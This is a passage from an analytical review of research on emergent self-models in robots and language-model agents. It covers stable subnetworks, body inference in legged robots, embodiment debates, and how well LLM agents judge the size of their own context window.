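In 2026, a group including one of Kwiatkowski's co-authors looked for an emergent self-representation. They proposed that the self is whatever stays most constant in an agent's experience, so if a robot learns one behaviour after another, the part of its network that represents the robot should change less than the parts that produce each behaviour.

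The main robot was a simulated quadruped with eight joints on a flat floor. Its policy was a small network with two hidden layers of 150 neurons each. The robot learned to walk, then to wiggle (turn on the spot), then to bob up and down, and then to walk again, for up to 50 rounds. Each phase ended when performance levelled off. Only the policy's weights carried over to the next phase, and only the reward changed. Control robots trained in phases in the same way but practised a single behaviour throughout.

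To compare the network before and after each switch, the researchers collected a fixed set of body states from successful episodes of all three behaviours and ran every saved policy on it. Otherwise, neurons might have appeared to change only because a bobbing robot encounters different states from a walking one.

They then measured which neurons were active together. Each neuron's activations across the reference states form a list of numbers, a, which the researchers rescaled to have an average of zero. The co-activation of neurons i and j is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

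Rᵢⱼ = (aᵢ · aⱼ) / (|aᵢ| |aⱼ|)

A value of 1 means the two neurons rise and fall together, −1 means one rises as the other falls, and 0 means their activity is uncorrelated. The values for all pairs make up the co-activation matrix. The researchers linked any two neurons whose value was at least 0.70 or at most −0.70, and treated each connected group as a subnetwork. They called the largest group in each layer the self subnetwork and combined all the others into the task subnetwork.

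Neurons can exchange roles during training, so the researchers also used an algorithm to match each neuron before a switch with one after it. The algorithm chose the one-to-one pairing with the highest overall similarity in activity. Each pair's persistence score averages how closely the neuron's activity matched its earlier activity and how closely its co-activation with other neurons matched the earlier pattern. A score of 1 means that neither changed.

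Across 916 switches in ten training runs, the task subnetwork changed by an average of 16.9 percentage points more than the self subnetwork. For example, the gap would be about this size if the self subnetwork changed by 10% on average and the task subnetwork by 27% (persistence of 0.90 and 0.73). Control robots that practised one behaviour showed little or no gap in the first layer and at most a small one in the second.

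The researchers calculated a p-value of about 10⁻⁵⁹⁵⁶ for the gap, but they warn against taking it literally because successive switches in the same run are not independent. The number of runs, ten, is a better measure of the amount of evidence. The gap still varied little from switch to switch, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points.

The scoring method may account for some of the gap. The self subnetwork is defined as the largest group of neurons with similar activity. A neuron with many near-duplicates is more likely to find a good match after a switch than one with an unusual pattern, even if the network has reorganised just as much around both. The controls don't fully rule this out, because their first layers did not contain such a clear group.

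The researchers also tested whether the self subnetwork mattered for learning. As a robot moved on to a new behaviour, they froze the incoming weights of some of its neurons to stop those neurons from learning. Freezing neurons in the self subnetwork did less harm than freezing the same number in the task subnetwork, by a median of 1.6% across 594 matched pairs of runs. In a separate lesion test, they replaced the learned weights of up to 40 neurons per layer with random ones. This did more harm in the self subnetwork than in the task subnetwork, by a median of 0.6% and a mean of 2.6% across 504 pairs.

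Both results are in the direction the researchers predicted, but they are small. The freezing result kept its direction in 92.7% of random resamples of the pairs, and the lesion result in 91.3%. Ranking the runs within each type of switch, which keeps behaviours with large rewards from dominating, raised both figures above 99%.

The persistence gap also appeared in a six-legged robot with 18 joints and in a robot arm that learned sets of three to five tasks, such as hammering and closing a tap. The co-activation threshold was 0.55 for the six-legged robot and 0.9 for the arm. On the original quadruped, the gap remained over a broad middle range of thresholds and collapsed only at about 0.95 and above, so it doesn't seem to depend on one particular threshold.

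### A self or a shared backbone?

The experiment gives good evidence that part of the network stays comparatively stable when the robot changes behaviour. Whether this part is a self-model depends on what information it carries, and we can't tell that from its stability alone. Walking, wiggling and bobbing all involve the same body, but they also involve the same gravity, floor and sensor arrangement, and neurons that dealt with any of these could stay stable. Similarly, a language model fine-tuned on one task after another would presumably retain its knowledge of grammar, which is not a self-model.

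Networks without bodies can also develop stable parts. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained image classifiers to recognise five categories of picture and then five others. The layers near the input changed little during the second task, while those near the output changed a lot. Freezing the lowest layers barely affected how well the networks learned the new categories, and resetting the highest layers to their earlier values substantially improved accuracy on the old ones. The stable layers can't have been modelling a body, yet they passed much the same freezing test as the robot's self subnetwork. In the robot arm, too, earlier layers generally changed less than later ones.

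The stable layers of a network can be near the input or deeper in. *The Tunnel Effect* (2023) reports image-classification experiments in which the earlier layers caused the loss of performance on old tasks, while the deeper layers were unaffected. In both patterns, some layers are general enough to serve more than one task.

A controller can also reuse movements across tasks. In *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent*, Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019) trained single networks, without a built-in self-model, to control a simulated rat in four tasks: jumping over gaps, foraging in a maze, climbing out of a bowl, and tapping a ball twice with the right delay. The layers that produced motor commands represented shared behaviours, such as running, in fairly similar ways across tasks, while the layers that fed into them were much more specific to each task. Networks with one motor layer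 shared more across tasks than networks with three. The rat's body was the same in all of them, so how much a network shares depends partly on its capacity.

In the 2026 experiment, the size of the robot arm's self subnetwork varied with the set of tasks, although the arm stayed the same. The researchers suggest that the amount of persistent structure may depend on the number and kind of tasks the robot learns. This fits well with the subnetwork being a backbone shared across tasks, but it doesn't rule out a self-model, since different tasks may require different facts about the body.

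The way a robot's sensor readings and motor commands are arranged may matter more than it seems. In *The Robot Is Not Its Description*, Malladi, Sangwan and colleagues (2026) tested policies that had learned to control 100 simulated bodies. They left each robot physically unchanged but rewrote the conventions for describing it, such as which direction of bend counts as positive at each joint and the order in which the parts appear. On 80 familiar robots, the average score fell from 4,030.6 to 51.6. The same policies scored 1,489.6 on 98 robots with new bodies. Reversing the joint directions alone left only 3.6% of the original performance. Converting all the inputs and commands back to the old conventions fully restored it.

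These policies may still have had good information about their bodies, since a person who knew their own legs perfectly would also fall over if the signal for "bend" suddenly meant "straighten". But the result shows how heavily a learned controller can depend on the conventions of its inputs and outputs. Those conventions stayed the same while the quadruped learned to walk, wiggle and bob, so its stable neurons could be handling them.

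The researchers partly answer these objections. They used the simulator's default physics so nobody could attribute the result to specially tuned settings, and they found the same pattern in three different robots. They do not call the stable structure an explicit model, but they think neurons that keep working together across behaviours are likely to be coordinating a representation centred on the body. However, the default physics also stayed constant, and each network controlled only one robot. The main evidence that the stable neurons represent the body is still their stability, which a shared backbone would explain equally well.

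The four conditions for a self-model help explain why the experiment can't settle the question. The tasks varied, so training favoured keeping information that all three behaviours could use. But the body and the floor stayed the same, so training didn't particularly favour representing them separately.

### Changing the body and keeping the tasks

A better test would change the robot's body and keep the tasks the same. The researchers suggest studying robots whose bodies people repair, extend or reconfigure over time.

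To test what the stable neurons represent, the researchers could lengthen the quadruped's legs after it has learned to walk and, in a separate run, make the floor more slippery. Each change would be large enough to halve the robot's walking score, and the robot would then relearn. The longer legs should alter the neurons more than the slippery floor does if the neurons mainly represent the body, whereas both changes should alter them about equally if they are a general backbone. In a third run, the researchers could reverse the joint directions without changing the body or the floor, to see how much the same neurons depend on the conventions of the robot's sensors and motors.

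Using many bodies would also help to separate information about one particular body from skills that every robot needs. If a robot has only one body, both can stay the same when the task changes, so persistence across tasks can't distinguish them. In *Knowledge Diversion for Efficient Morphology Control and Policy Transfer*, Feng, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a controller on 100 bodies and five tasks. They divided its weights in advance into parts specific to certain bodies, parts specific to certain tasks, and parts that all bodies and tasks share. Because they built this division in, their controller isn't evidence that one would emerge, but it does show that training across many bodies and several tasks is practical.

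Researchers would then have to examine what the network represents. *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) describes a network trained on several four-legged robots. The network's internal state forms clusters that correspond to the different robots, so an observer can tell which robot it is controlling. Within each cluster, the state varies smoothly with the robot's speed. But the network receives a description of the robot's body at every step, so the clusters may just reflect that input.

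To test for emergence, researchers would have to withhold the description of the robot's body, so that the policy could infer the body only from how it moved. If clusters still formed, the researchers could shift the policy's internal state from the short-legged cluster to the long-legged one while a short-legged robot walked. If the policy used this information as a self-model, it should then move the robot's short legs as if they were long.

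## What do reinforcement-learning agents learn about themselves when trained only on a task?

Researchers can look for neurons that stay stable, or they can choose a particular fact about an agent, such as whether it has just hit a wall, and test whether training on a task has put that fact into the agent's memory. They have tested for an agent's position and collisions, the part of a screen it controls, and the kind of body it has. Some of these agents learned only from rewards for the task. Others had extra help, such as a second network trained to predict the agent's actions, so they are weaker evidence about what agents learn about themselves from the task alone.

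### Position and collisions

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated agent to navigate buildings it couldn't see. The agent is a cylinder 20 centimetres wide that can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. At each step it receives the coordinates of its goal, its previous action, and its own position and heading relative to where it started. It has no camera or touch sensor. To succeed, it has to stop within 20 centimetres of the goal in at most 2,000 steps.

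The agent's policy is a recurrent network, whose memory is a set of internal values carried from one step to the next. The agent trained for about 2 billion steps in virtual copies of 483 real buildings and earned rewards for getting closer to the goal and for stopping there. The network had no component for maps or collisions, and neither was part of the reward, so whatever the memory held about them came from the navigation task alone. The sensor supplied the agent's current position, so the agent did not have to learn to work it out.

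Wijmans and colleagues tested the agent in 18 new buildings, where it reached its goal 95.1% of the time. Its routes averaged 62.9% efficiency, measured as the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path taken, with failures counted as zero. A simple rule of heading for the goal and following any wall in the way scored 46%, even when an oracle chose which way to turn at each wall.

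The agent's success depended on its memory. When the researchers rebuilt the memory from only the latest observation, the agent almost never reached the goal. Performance improved as the memory covered more steps, up to about 1,000, over which the agent travelled 89 metres on average.

Wijmans and colleagues trained a linear probe on the agent's memory to tell whether its last action had run into something. The probe was right 98% of the time in new buildings, and one that used only ten of the network's 3,072 memory values was still right 96% of the time. The agent can work out that it has hit a wall if it tried to move forward and its position barely changed. They compared the probe with guessing, which is right 50% of the time, and not with an untrained network, which might also retain some trace of the last movement. But the agent spends most of its time following walls, which would be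 hard without using information about collisions.

The memory also held information about where the agent had been. A decoder could estimate its position 100 steps earlier to within about 1.0 metre, compared with 3.2 metres for a decoder given memories from unrelated journeys. The decoder was less accurate for detours that turned out to be useless. It predicted the agent's position ten steps ahead better than chance, but did no better than chance at longer range. Wijmans and colleagues point out that the agent often has to backtrack, and it wouldn't have taken a dead end if its memory had already contained information about its future position. An agent can therefore control its body well with little information about its own later actions, as the theorems about world models would allow.

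To test whether the memory was usable, the researchers trained a second agent of the same design to repeat the first agent's journey, starting with the first agent's final memory. The second agent took shortcuts through places the first had never visited, and its routes were 85.0% efficient, compared with 62.9% for the first agent. This difference overstates the memory's effect, partly because the second agent attempted only journeys that the first had completed. Second agents that started with a blank memory, or with the memory of an untrained network moved along the same route, scored about 13 points lower than the one with the trained memory. This gap is the better measure of what the first agent had learned to store.

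Most of that information was probably about the building. Another decoder could draw a rough floor plan from the memory. The predicted and true plans overlapped by 32.5% on average, compared with 12.5% for an untrained network's memory. In a test more informative about the agent itself, the researchers switched off the position sensor and trained a second agent to navigate using only the transplanted memory and its own previous actions. It often completed journeys of up to five metres. To do that, it had to keep track of its own position from the moves it had made, allowing for those that a wall had blocked. The training required some additional rewards, such as one for turning towards the goal, so the agent didn't learn this from the original task alone.

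What an agent learns depends on how varied its training is, and may also depend on its sensors. Wijmans and colleagues trained some agents in a single building with coordinates that never changed. These agents memorised the shortest routes, never learned to follow walls, and failed every time in a new building. When the agent had a depth camera, the evidence for a map in memory was mixed. By one measure, an untrained network's memory gave slightly better floor plans than a trained one's (42.9% overlap against 40.1%), but by another the trained network did better. This suggests that an agent has less reason to remember a wall it can see whenever it needs to.

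### What the agent controls

An agent playing a video game receives images with several moving objects but controls only one of them. In the Atari game Freeway, it controls a chicken crossing a road, and the cars move the same way whatever it does. *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2018) uses this difference to find the avatar, the figure the agent controls, without specifying what it looks like.

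They trained an extra network alongside the policy. It receives two consecutive frames and predicts which action the agent took between them. It divides the screen into a 9 × 9 grid, and every cell produces a score for each possible action. The network then combines the scores:

p(action) = softmax( Σ αᵢⱼ eᵢⱼ )

Here eᵢⱼ is the list of scores from the cell in row i and column j, αᵢⱼ is the weight the network gives that cell, and the softmax function turns the totals into probabilities. The weights add up to 1. Cells that contain only cars don't help predict the action, so training shifts the weight to the cell with the chicken. The cell with the most weight serves as an estimate of the avatar's location. Choi and colleagues checked this estimate against the true location in four games, and it was typically one or two cells off.

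They used the avatar's learned location to encourage exploration. The agent earned a bonus of 1/√n, where n is the number of times it had been in the same place, in the same room and with the same score. In Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare, the bonus raised the average score from 13 to 6,635 after 100 million steps. Using the avatar's true location gave 6,600, so greater precision wouldn't have helped. In Venture, the learned location gave a score of 204 and the true one gave 1,100, so greater precision would have helped there. With a stronger learning algorithm and 500 million steps, the bonus raised the score in Montezuma's Revenge from 29 to 11,618. Some of these gains may come from counting rooms and scores instead of locations.

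This self-information came from an auxiliary objective. The designers chose to predict the agent's actions, extracted the location from the weights and built the bonus around it. The policy never receives the location as an input. The location affects only the rewards the policy learns from. The experiment shows that information about what an agent controls can be very useful and can be learned without labels, but it does not show that a policy trained only to score points would form it.

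The method also needs the agent's actions to vary and to have visible effects. While the avatar in Montezuma's Revenge is mid-jump, pressing a button does nothing, so the frames don't show which button the agent pressed. If the agent nearly always chooses the same action, the network can predict it without finding the avatar.

### Predicting the body and finding the object

Learning about its body can also teach an agent about the world. In *Learning Awareness Models*, Amos, Dinh and colleagues (2018) simulated a robot hand with 13 motors and 132 sensor readings, including joint angles and pressures. In each episode, they programmed the hand to close and open three times with a block, cylinder or ellipsoid beneath it. They trained a network to predict the hand's sensor readings up to 100 steps ahead, without giving it a picture of the object or any information about its shape.

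They then froze the network and trained a classifier to identify the object from the network's internal state. The classifier could still identify it when the hand was open and touching nothing. The network had kept information about the object's shape because the shape would affect what the hand felt at the next grasp. The team got a similar result with a physical hand and 1,140 recorded grasps, where they recovered the orientation of a foam wedge the hand had squeezed.

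Amos and colleagues also used the network for planning. When they searched for movements to maximise fingertip pressure, the hand usually squeezed the object, but it often made a tight fist and pressed its fingers into its own palm. Both plans depend on predictions about the body, and the first also depends on the object.

The designers built in the body prediction here and trained the predictor without any task reward. Information about something outside the body emerged from that training. A network that accurately predicts its own sensations has to represent whatever causes them, so it can carry information about itself and its surroundings without distinguishing between the two.

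### Which body the agent has

A robot that may start up in any of thousands of bodies has to find out which one it has, and its own movements can provide the evidence. *RoboAda* (2026) describes a simple way to use them. A network trained on the normal robot takes a movement that has just happened and estimates what command the normal body would have needed to produce it. If that is half the command the robot sent, the motor is probably working at half strength. A constant difference between the estimated and sent commands suggests a steady outside force, and a difference that appears when the robot grasps something suggests a load.

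The best-known method for legged robots is rapid motor adaptation, or RMA, from Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*. They train it in simulation in two phases. In the first, a policy learns to walk by reinforcement learning while receiving 17 facts that a real robot couldn't measure directly: the mass and position of its load, the strength of each of its 12 motors, the friction of the ground and the height of the terrain. A small network, μ, compresses these facts, e, into a vector of eight numbers, z. The policy, π, then chooses an action from the robot's current state x, its previous action and this vector:

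z = μ(e)

aₜ = π(xₜ, aₜ₋₁, z)

Reinforcement learning trains μ and π together, so the eight numbers come to hold whatever helps the robot choose its movements.

In the second phase, another network learns to estimate z without the 17 facts. It receives the robot's states and actions from the last half-second, and training reduces the squared difference between its estimate ẑ and the true z. The robot walks using these estimates while it collects the training data, even when they are poor, so the network learns from stumbles as well as smooth walking. On the real robot, the weights of both networks are fixed. The estimator updates ẑ ten times a second, while the policy issues a hundred commands a second.

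In simulations where conditions changed during each episode, robots using RMA succeeded in 73.5% of trials, compared with 76.2% when they were given the true z and 52.1% without the adaptation network. When a real robot stepped onto an oily plastic sheet, two of the eight numbers changed as its feet began to slip. They stayed changed after the robot recovered its rhythm, while the ground was still slippery.

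The policy uses ẑ, but ẑ is only partly about the robot. Kumar and colleagues note that the vector can merge causes with identical effects, so it need not separate a weak motor from a slippery floor as long as it leads to the right action. Estimating all the physical quantities separately worked less well, with a success rate of 56.5%.

RMA's designers chose the 17 facts, and the second network learned from the correct answers, so this self-model did not form unprompted either. The task determined only which parts of those facts the policy kept. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) raises another objection: networks of this kind learn correlations between recent movements and hidden facts without learning to predict how the robot will move. It argues that they therefore react to severe disturbances instead of anticipating them. By the definition used here, information that helps to choose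 actions is enough for a self-model, but the objection is a good reason to test these robots on changes unlike any in their training.

Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025), in *LocoFormer*, used neither the list of facts nor the correct answers. They generated about 100,000 simulated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels, and varied their joints, masses and motor control. One policy learned to walk in all of them by reinforcement learning, without a description of the body it was in. Its transformer network can use up to about 18 seconds of the robot's history and keeps this memory after a fall. Training rewarded the total over several attempts, so a fall could raise the total if it revealed something about the body that helped in later attempts.

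The researchers tested the policy in simulation on ten commercial and research robots that it hadn't trained on, and scored each robot's progress towards a goal from 0 to 1. The policy averaged 0.96 immediately and 0.98 after five seconds of practice. Policies trained specifically for each robot averaged 0.99. A policy that received a description of the robot's body but had a much shorter memory averaged 0.78. Because that policy differed in both the description and the memory, its lower score doesn't show that experience is better than a description.

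The policy also coped with changes to real robots. When the researchers locked one knee of a four-legged robot, it tipped forward, then shifted its weight and walked on three legs after two or three seconds. The policy had not been trained on any three-legged robots. After the researchers cut off another robot's lower legs, it stepped in place for seven or eight seconds, then began to walk with large swings of its thighs. A two-legged robot without ankles fell on its first attempt and walked steadily on its third.

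Liu and colleagues also examined the network's internal states as it controlled four kinds of humanoid. In the first second, the average states were similar for all four. By five seconds they had separated into clusters, one for each body type. This time the clusters can't just reflect a description of the body, because the policy never received one. But Liu and colleagues didn't test what happens when the state is shifted from one cluster to another, so the clusters could partly reflect the different ways the robots were moving. The policy's behaviour is still strong evidence that it uses information about its current body, because no single gait would suit all these robots. Of the results so far, this is the clearest case of a self-model that formed because a task made it useful.

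Training only on a task may not be the most efficient way to get a self-model. In *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Li, Ai and colleagues (2026) instead used the correct values to train a separate network to estimate the range of each joint and the mass of the robot's trunk. Its estimates settled within 0.4 seconds of a sudden change. In simulation, the robot generally did better than one whose policy chose actions directly from its recent history, though Li and colleagues note that such policies usually need several seconds of history. On a real robot with one front leg restricted to 30% of its normal range, the method succeeded in eight of ten trials, compared with two of ten without adaptation. With a five-kilogram load, it succeeded in five of ten, compared with none.

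Other designers avoid the problem by telling the robot what body it has. *PolyMorph* (Oh, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) gives a walking policy the robot's design file and a summary of its recent movements. *OmniAct* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy on demonstrations from a huge range of generated robot arms, with the position and axis of every joint as part of its input. The policy succeeded in 63.0% of trials with new arms in new scenes. On some of the same tasks, OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 41.1% of trials with unfamiliar arms, compared with 64.7% for the *OmniAct* policy. With twice as many steps, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 54.8%. A model without that specialised training can evidently control an unfamiliar body with some success, but these scores don't measure how much it learned from the arm's own movements.

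### From an unknown body to an unknown harness

A language model in a new harness is in a similar position to a walking policy in a new body. Its weights are fixed, but what it can do depends on tools that may differ from those it trained with. Suppose a coding agent has a search tool that returns at most 50 results, with no warning when it leaves some out. The agent looks for every use of a function before renaming it, finds 50, and changes them all. If the project contains 200 uses, the program breaks. If the agent noticed that several unrelated searches had each returned exactly 50 results, it could infer the limit and search one folder at a time. The limit restricts the agent much as a weak motor restricts a robot, and in both cases the evidence is a mismatch between what the agent tried to do and what happened.

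Body inference is a closer parallel to language models than the other two kinds of self-information. The blind navigator receives its position from a sensor, and the Atari network locates a figure on a screen. The policy in *LocoFormer* has to infer a changing fact about its own abilities from its recent history, using a transformer with fixed weights. Liu and colleagues compare this to the way language models adapt to new tasks from the text in their context.

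Harnesses usually describe their tools in words, so a language model is also a little like a robot that is given its design file. But a description can be incomplete or out of date. It may list the search tool but not the tool's limit, just as a design file won't record a worn motor. The agent then has to rely on experience, and in that case the comparison with robots is weaker.

A robot gets far more feedback than a coding agent. The policy in *LocoFormer* sends 50 commands a second, or 250 in the five seconds the clusters take to separate, and the joint readings show the effect of each. A coding agent may search only a few times in a task, and most of its searches may return fewer than 50 results. But one error message that names a missing permission can be more informative than hundreds of joint readings, so the hard cases for a language model are the failures that produce no message.

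Robots also practise in many more bodies. With 100,000 of them, a policy does better by learning to identify its current body than by memorising each one. A language model trained in only a few harnesses, with tools that always worked as described, could earn its rewards without ever checking those tools. It might then fail in a new harness, as the agents that practised in a single building failed in every new one. Training a model in thousands of harnesses with different hidden limits and faults would be closer to *LocoFormer*. Even then, the model would have learned a lot about search tools from its pretraining text, so researchers would have to choose limits that it couldn't guess.

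The robot's history is also a single stream of one body's commands and their effects, in order. The survey *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) stresses that a history can identify a body only if it shows how commands affect the present system, and that more history helps only if it distinguishes between possible causes. A language model's context mixes its own tool calls with instructions, files and messages from other people and programs. It might include a log from another agent whose search tool had no limit. When the context fills up, the harness may summarize the early searches as having found every use of the function, which removes the repeated count of 50 that would have revealed the problem.

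## Can a system without a body have anything like proprioception?

Comparing a new harness to a new body makes sense only if a harness can do for a language model some of what a body does for a robot. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists think it can't. In their view, a sense of one's own state comes from living and moving in a body, so a program that processes text has nothing of its own to sense.

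### The embodiment objection

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) argues that language models are not autonomous agents. It starts from embodied and enactive theories, which explain minds by what living creatures do in their surroundings rather than by computations in the head. On this view, an agent must meet conditions of individuality, normativity and interactional asymmetry.

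Individuality requires a system to produce itself, or at least keep itself going, and in doing so to separate itself from its environment. Normativity requires its standards of success to come from its own needs. Interactional asymmetry requires the system, rather than its surroundings, to be the source of what it does. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism makes the chemicals it consists of and the membrane that separates it from the water. Because it has to keep making them to survive, sugar is good for it and poisons are bad. It also adjusts its swimming to reach the sugar.

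According to Barandiaran and Almendros, a language model fails the individuality condition because it depends on people and machines to maintain it, and its own activity leaves it unchanged. It is also unclear whether the individual would be the text passing through the network, the network itself or the hardware. The model fails the normativity condition because engineers choose the quantity that training minimises, and the model is in no danger of falling apart if it does badly. They add that models can often find errors in their earlier answers when asked, but never notice them otherwise. This last point is out of date, because coding agents now routinely run tests and correct their own mistakes without being asked, although people still set their goals.

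Barandiaran and Almendros give a more qualified verdict on interactional asymmetry. A bare model only responds to prompts, but its outputs become part of its later input. They accept that memory, planning and tools make the model more of a source of its own activity, so it only partly fails this condition.

They may be right about autonomous agency, but a self-model requires much less. The walking policy in *LocoFormer* doesn't meet the first two conditions either. Engineers build and repair its robots and chose its rewards, and the policy has no needs of its own that a fall would threaten. Yet it gathers information about its current body and uses that information to walk. So a language model could fail the same conditions and still have a self-model.

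Barandiaran and Almendros point out that a model given a static image lacks the loop in which an agent's actions change what it senses next, and what it senses shapes its later actions. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) goes further and holds that a language model has no sensorimotor coupling at all. If that were true of language-model agents, they could not learn about themselves from the results of their actions.

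### Acting through text

A language model that answers one question and stops gets no feedback from its actions. But a harness gives an agent this feedback by including the results of its edits and commands in its next input.

Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, define embodiment in a way that doesn't require limbs and that such a loop could satisfy. A system meets their indicator if it models how its outputs affect its later inputs and uses that model in perception or control. They propose this as a sign of consciousness, which is not at issue here, but it also accurately describes what a self-modeling robot does.

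The loop alone doesn't meet this standard. A thermostat's output also affects its later input, but the thermostat doesn't model the connection. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a system that has mastered the connection should anticipate how its actions will change what it senses and be surprised when the expected change doesn't happen. Its perception should also rest on practical knowledge of how things behave when it acts on them.

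Researchers could test the first two of these in a coding agent by secretly making its editing tool discard every third change while reporting success. An agent that models the effects of its edits should notice when a test that ought to pass still fails, and recheck the file. An agent that only continues the text plausibly might go on as though the edit had worked.

Even an agent that passed this test might only have a good model of computers. Pretraining text contains many terminal logs, so a language model can predict what a command will print no matter who runs it. That knowledge is about the computer, much as the leg controller's predictions are partly about the floor. The knowledge becomes a self-model when the agent can predict what a command will do given its own tools and permissions. To learn that from its context, the agent also has to tell its own past actions apart from everyone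 else's, which is a separate ability.

The enactivist reply in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is that the links between action and sensation depend on which movements a particular body can make, how it can explore and how its senses are organised. The paper denies that these links are abstract input-output mappings that anyone could specify without a body.

This is a good argument against treating any stream of text as equivalent to a body, but a weaker one against virtual bodies. The *LocoFormer* policy trained in simulated bodies that were only equations relating commands to sensor readings, yet what it learned worked on real robots. The self-model needed a particular set of possible actions with particular effects, but the body didn't have to be physical during training. A language-model agent's harness also fixes what the agent can do and how much of the result it sees,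 although the harness may change with every task.

### A language model with a robot's sensors

Another response to the objection is to give a language model a body. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Sensorimotor Self-Recognition in Multimodal Large Language Model–Driven Robots*, connected Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that accepts text and images, to a wheeled robot. The robot had a camera, wheel sensors, an accelerometer and a laser rangefinder. The researchers didn't tell the model what it was connected to and replaced technical terms with vaguer ones, such as "proximity to obstacles" for the rangefinder.

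The robot explored for three and a half minutes and produced 657 sets of readings. For each set, the model estimated what kind of thing it was, how big it was, how it moved and what was around it. It also received a summary of its earlier estimates.

The model first described itself as a "static sensing unit" but soon settled on being a mobile robot. Gemini 2.0 Flash also scored the answers from 0 to 5, with averages of 3.27 for identity, 3.37 for movement, 3.14 for size and 2.59 for surroundings. The score for size looks generous, because the model's average estimate of the robot's length was 24 centimetres when the true length was 54, and its estimates of height and width were also off by more than 40%.

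The researchers then removed the inputs one at a time. Without the summary of earlier estimates, the scores jumped between 0 and 5 from one answer to the next. Without the camera, the average score for identity fell to 1.66, and the model often concluded that it was an inspection drone hovering in place. Removing any other single sensor made little difference. The model seems to have relied heavily on camera images and on general knowledge about which machines move around in such places.

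The researchers also fitted a statistical model to the scores and concluded from it that the system has to identify what it is before it can interpret its own movement, whereas a human infant works out what it is by moving. The data can't support such a strong conclusion, because each of the 657 answers drew on a summary of the previous ones, so they are far from independent.

This was one short run with one robot, and another copy of the same model graded the answers. The most serious limitation is that a separate navigation algorithm drove the robot. Gemini never chose a movement, so it couldn't compare what it had tried to do with what happened, which is how the policy in *LocoFormer* finds out about its body. The experiment shows that a pretrained model can roughly work out what body it has from sensor readings if the program around it keeps a record of its earlier estimates, but not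 that the model would use this information to control anything.

### Judging the size of one's own context

Proprioception concerns an agent's own current state, not how its actions affect the world. In *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish external embodiment, which is interaction with a physical or virtual world, from internal embodiment. Internal embodiment means tracking one's own internal state and keeping it within limits, as an animal does with its temperature and blood sugar. They write that most AI research has dealt with the external kind, and that current multimodal models generally don't monitor their internal states.

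A language-model agent has at least one quantity that it needs to keep within limits, the amount of text in its context window. In *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers*, Xu, Li and Zhang (2026) tested whether models can tell how much of the window they have used. They took transcripts from 29 agent runs, each ending where the agent first chose to move material out of its context, and removed every token count. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, then had to estimate the size of the whole transcript in tokens, estimate the size of individual blocks (a block is one message, such as the result of a tool call), and say which of two blocks was larger.

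The models estimated total size poorly. The median relative error ranged from 0.43 for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.84 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With an error of 0.84, a model might estimate a transcript of 60,000 tokens at under 10,000. For individual blocks, the median errors were 0.24 to 0.37. When two blocks differed in size by less than a factor of two, the models picked the larger one 67 to 75% of the time, so they could roughly judge relative size. Xu and colleagues counted tokens the same way for all four models, although each model divides text into tokens a little differently. That might explain a small part of the errors, but not errors this large.

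When the models had a dashboard, a table that lists the size of every block, the error in total size fell to zero for all four. This is unsurprising, since they only had to read the numbers. Their poor estimates without the dashboard are more informative, because they still had access to the whole transcript. A person who has just read a long report also can't say how many words it contained without counting them. A model that has to act at once would need to have kept a running estimate, and its training did little to encourage that.

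### What the dashboard is worth

Knowing the size of the context is only useful if it changes what the agent does. Xu and colleagues built a harness called VISTA that lets an agent archive any block of its context. The harness replaces the block with a short summary and saves the full text in a file that the agent can read later. VISTA's dashboard shows the size, age and status of each block and how much room is left. If the context goes over its limit, the harness disables the agent's ordinary tools until the agent has made room.

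The VISTA tests used Gemini 3 Flash, with a limit of 128,000 tokens, on 75 long tasks such as sorting through email or updating a spreadsheet. The agent solved 38 tasks with the full system and 28 with the archive but no dashboard. Without the dashboard, the agent couldn't see the sizes, and it moved material out of its context into the archive 255 times but read archived material back only 57 times. With the dashboard, it archived 69 times and read material back 105 times.

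The agent attempted each task once under each condition, so some of the difference between 28 and 38 could be chance. If we treat the two conditions as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the dashboard's effect runs from about −2 to 29 percentage points. A task-by-task comparison would be more precise, but Xu and colleagues give only totals for this set of tasks. On two other sets, with a different model, the dashboard raised the success rate from 50.0% to 58.0% and from 68.5% to 73.3%. The success rate was higher with the dashboard on all three sets, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

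The benefit should also depend on how tight the limit is, since an agent with plenty of room has no reason to know how much it has used. When the tasks involved about 8,000 tokens of material, VISTA solved 86.7% of them, and a standard agent that lets its context fill up solved 84.0%. At 128,000 tokens, the figures were 50.7% and 22.7%. These results are consistent with this expectation, but they are for the whole system, including the archive, so they don't isolate the effect of the dashboard.

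Xu and colleagues also prove how much an agent loses by not knowing which block to archive. Suppose a context over its limit contains n blocks. One block is κ times as large as each of the others, and the agent will never need it again but will need all the others. Archiving the large block makes enough room immediately. If the agent keeps it, the agent has to archive κ small blocks and bring all of them back later.

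Let I be the agent's information, in bits, about which block is the large one. A bit is enough to halve the number of equally likely candidates. If Z is the number of small blocks that the agent archives needlessly, its expected value satisfies

E[Z] ≥ κ (1 − (I + 1)/ν), where ν = log₂((n − κ)/κ)

whenever the right-hand side is positive.

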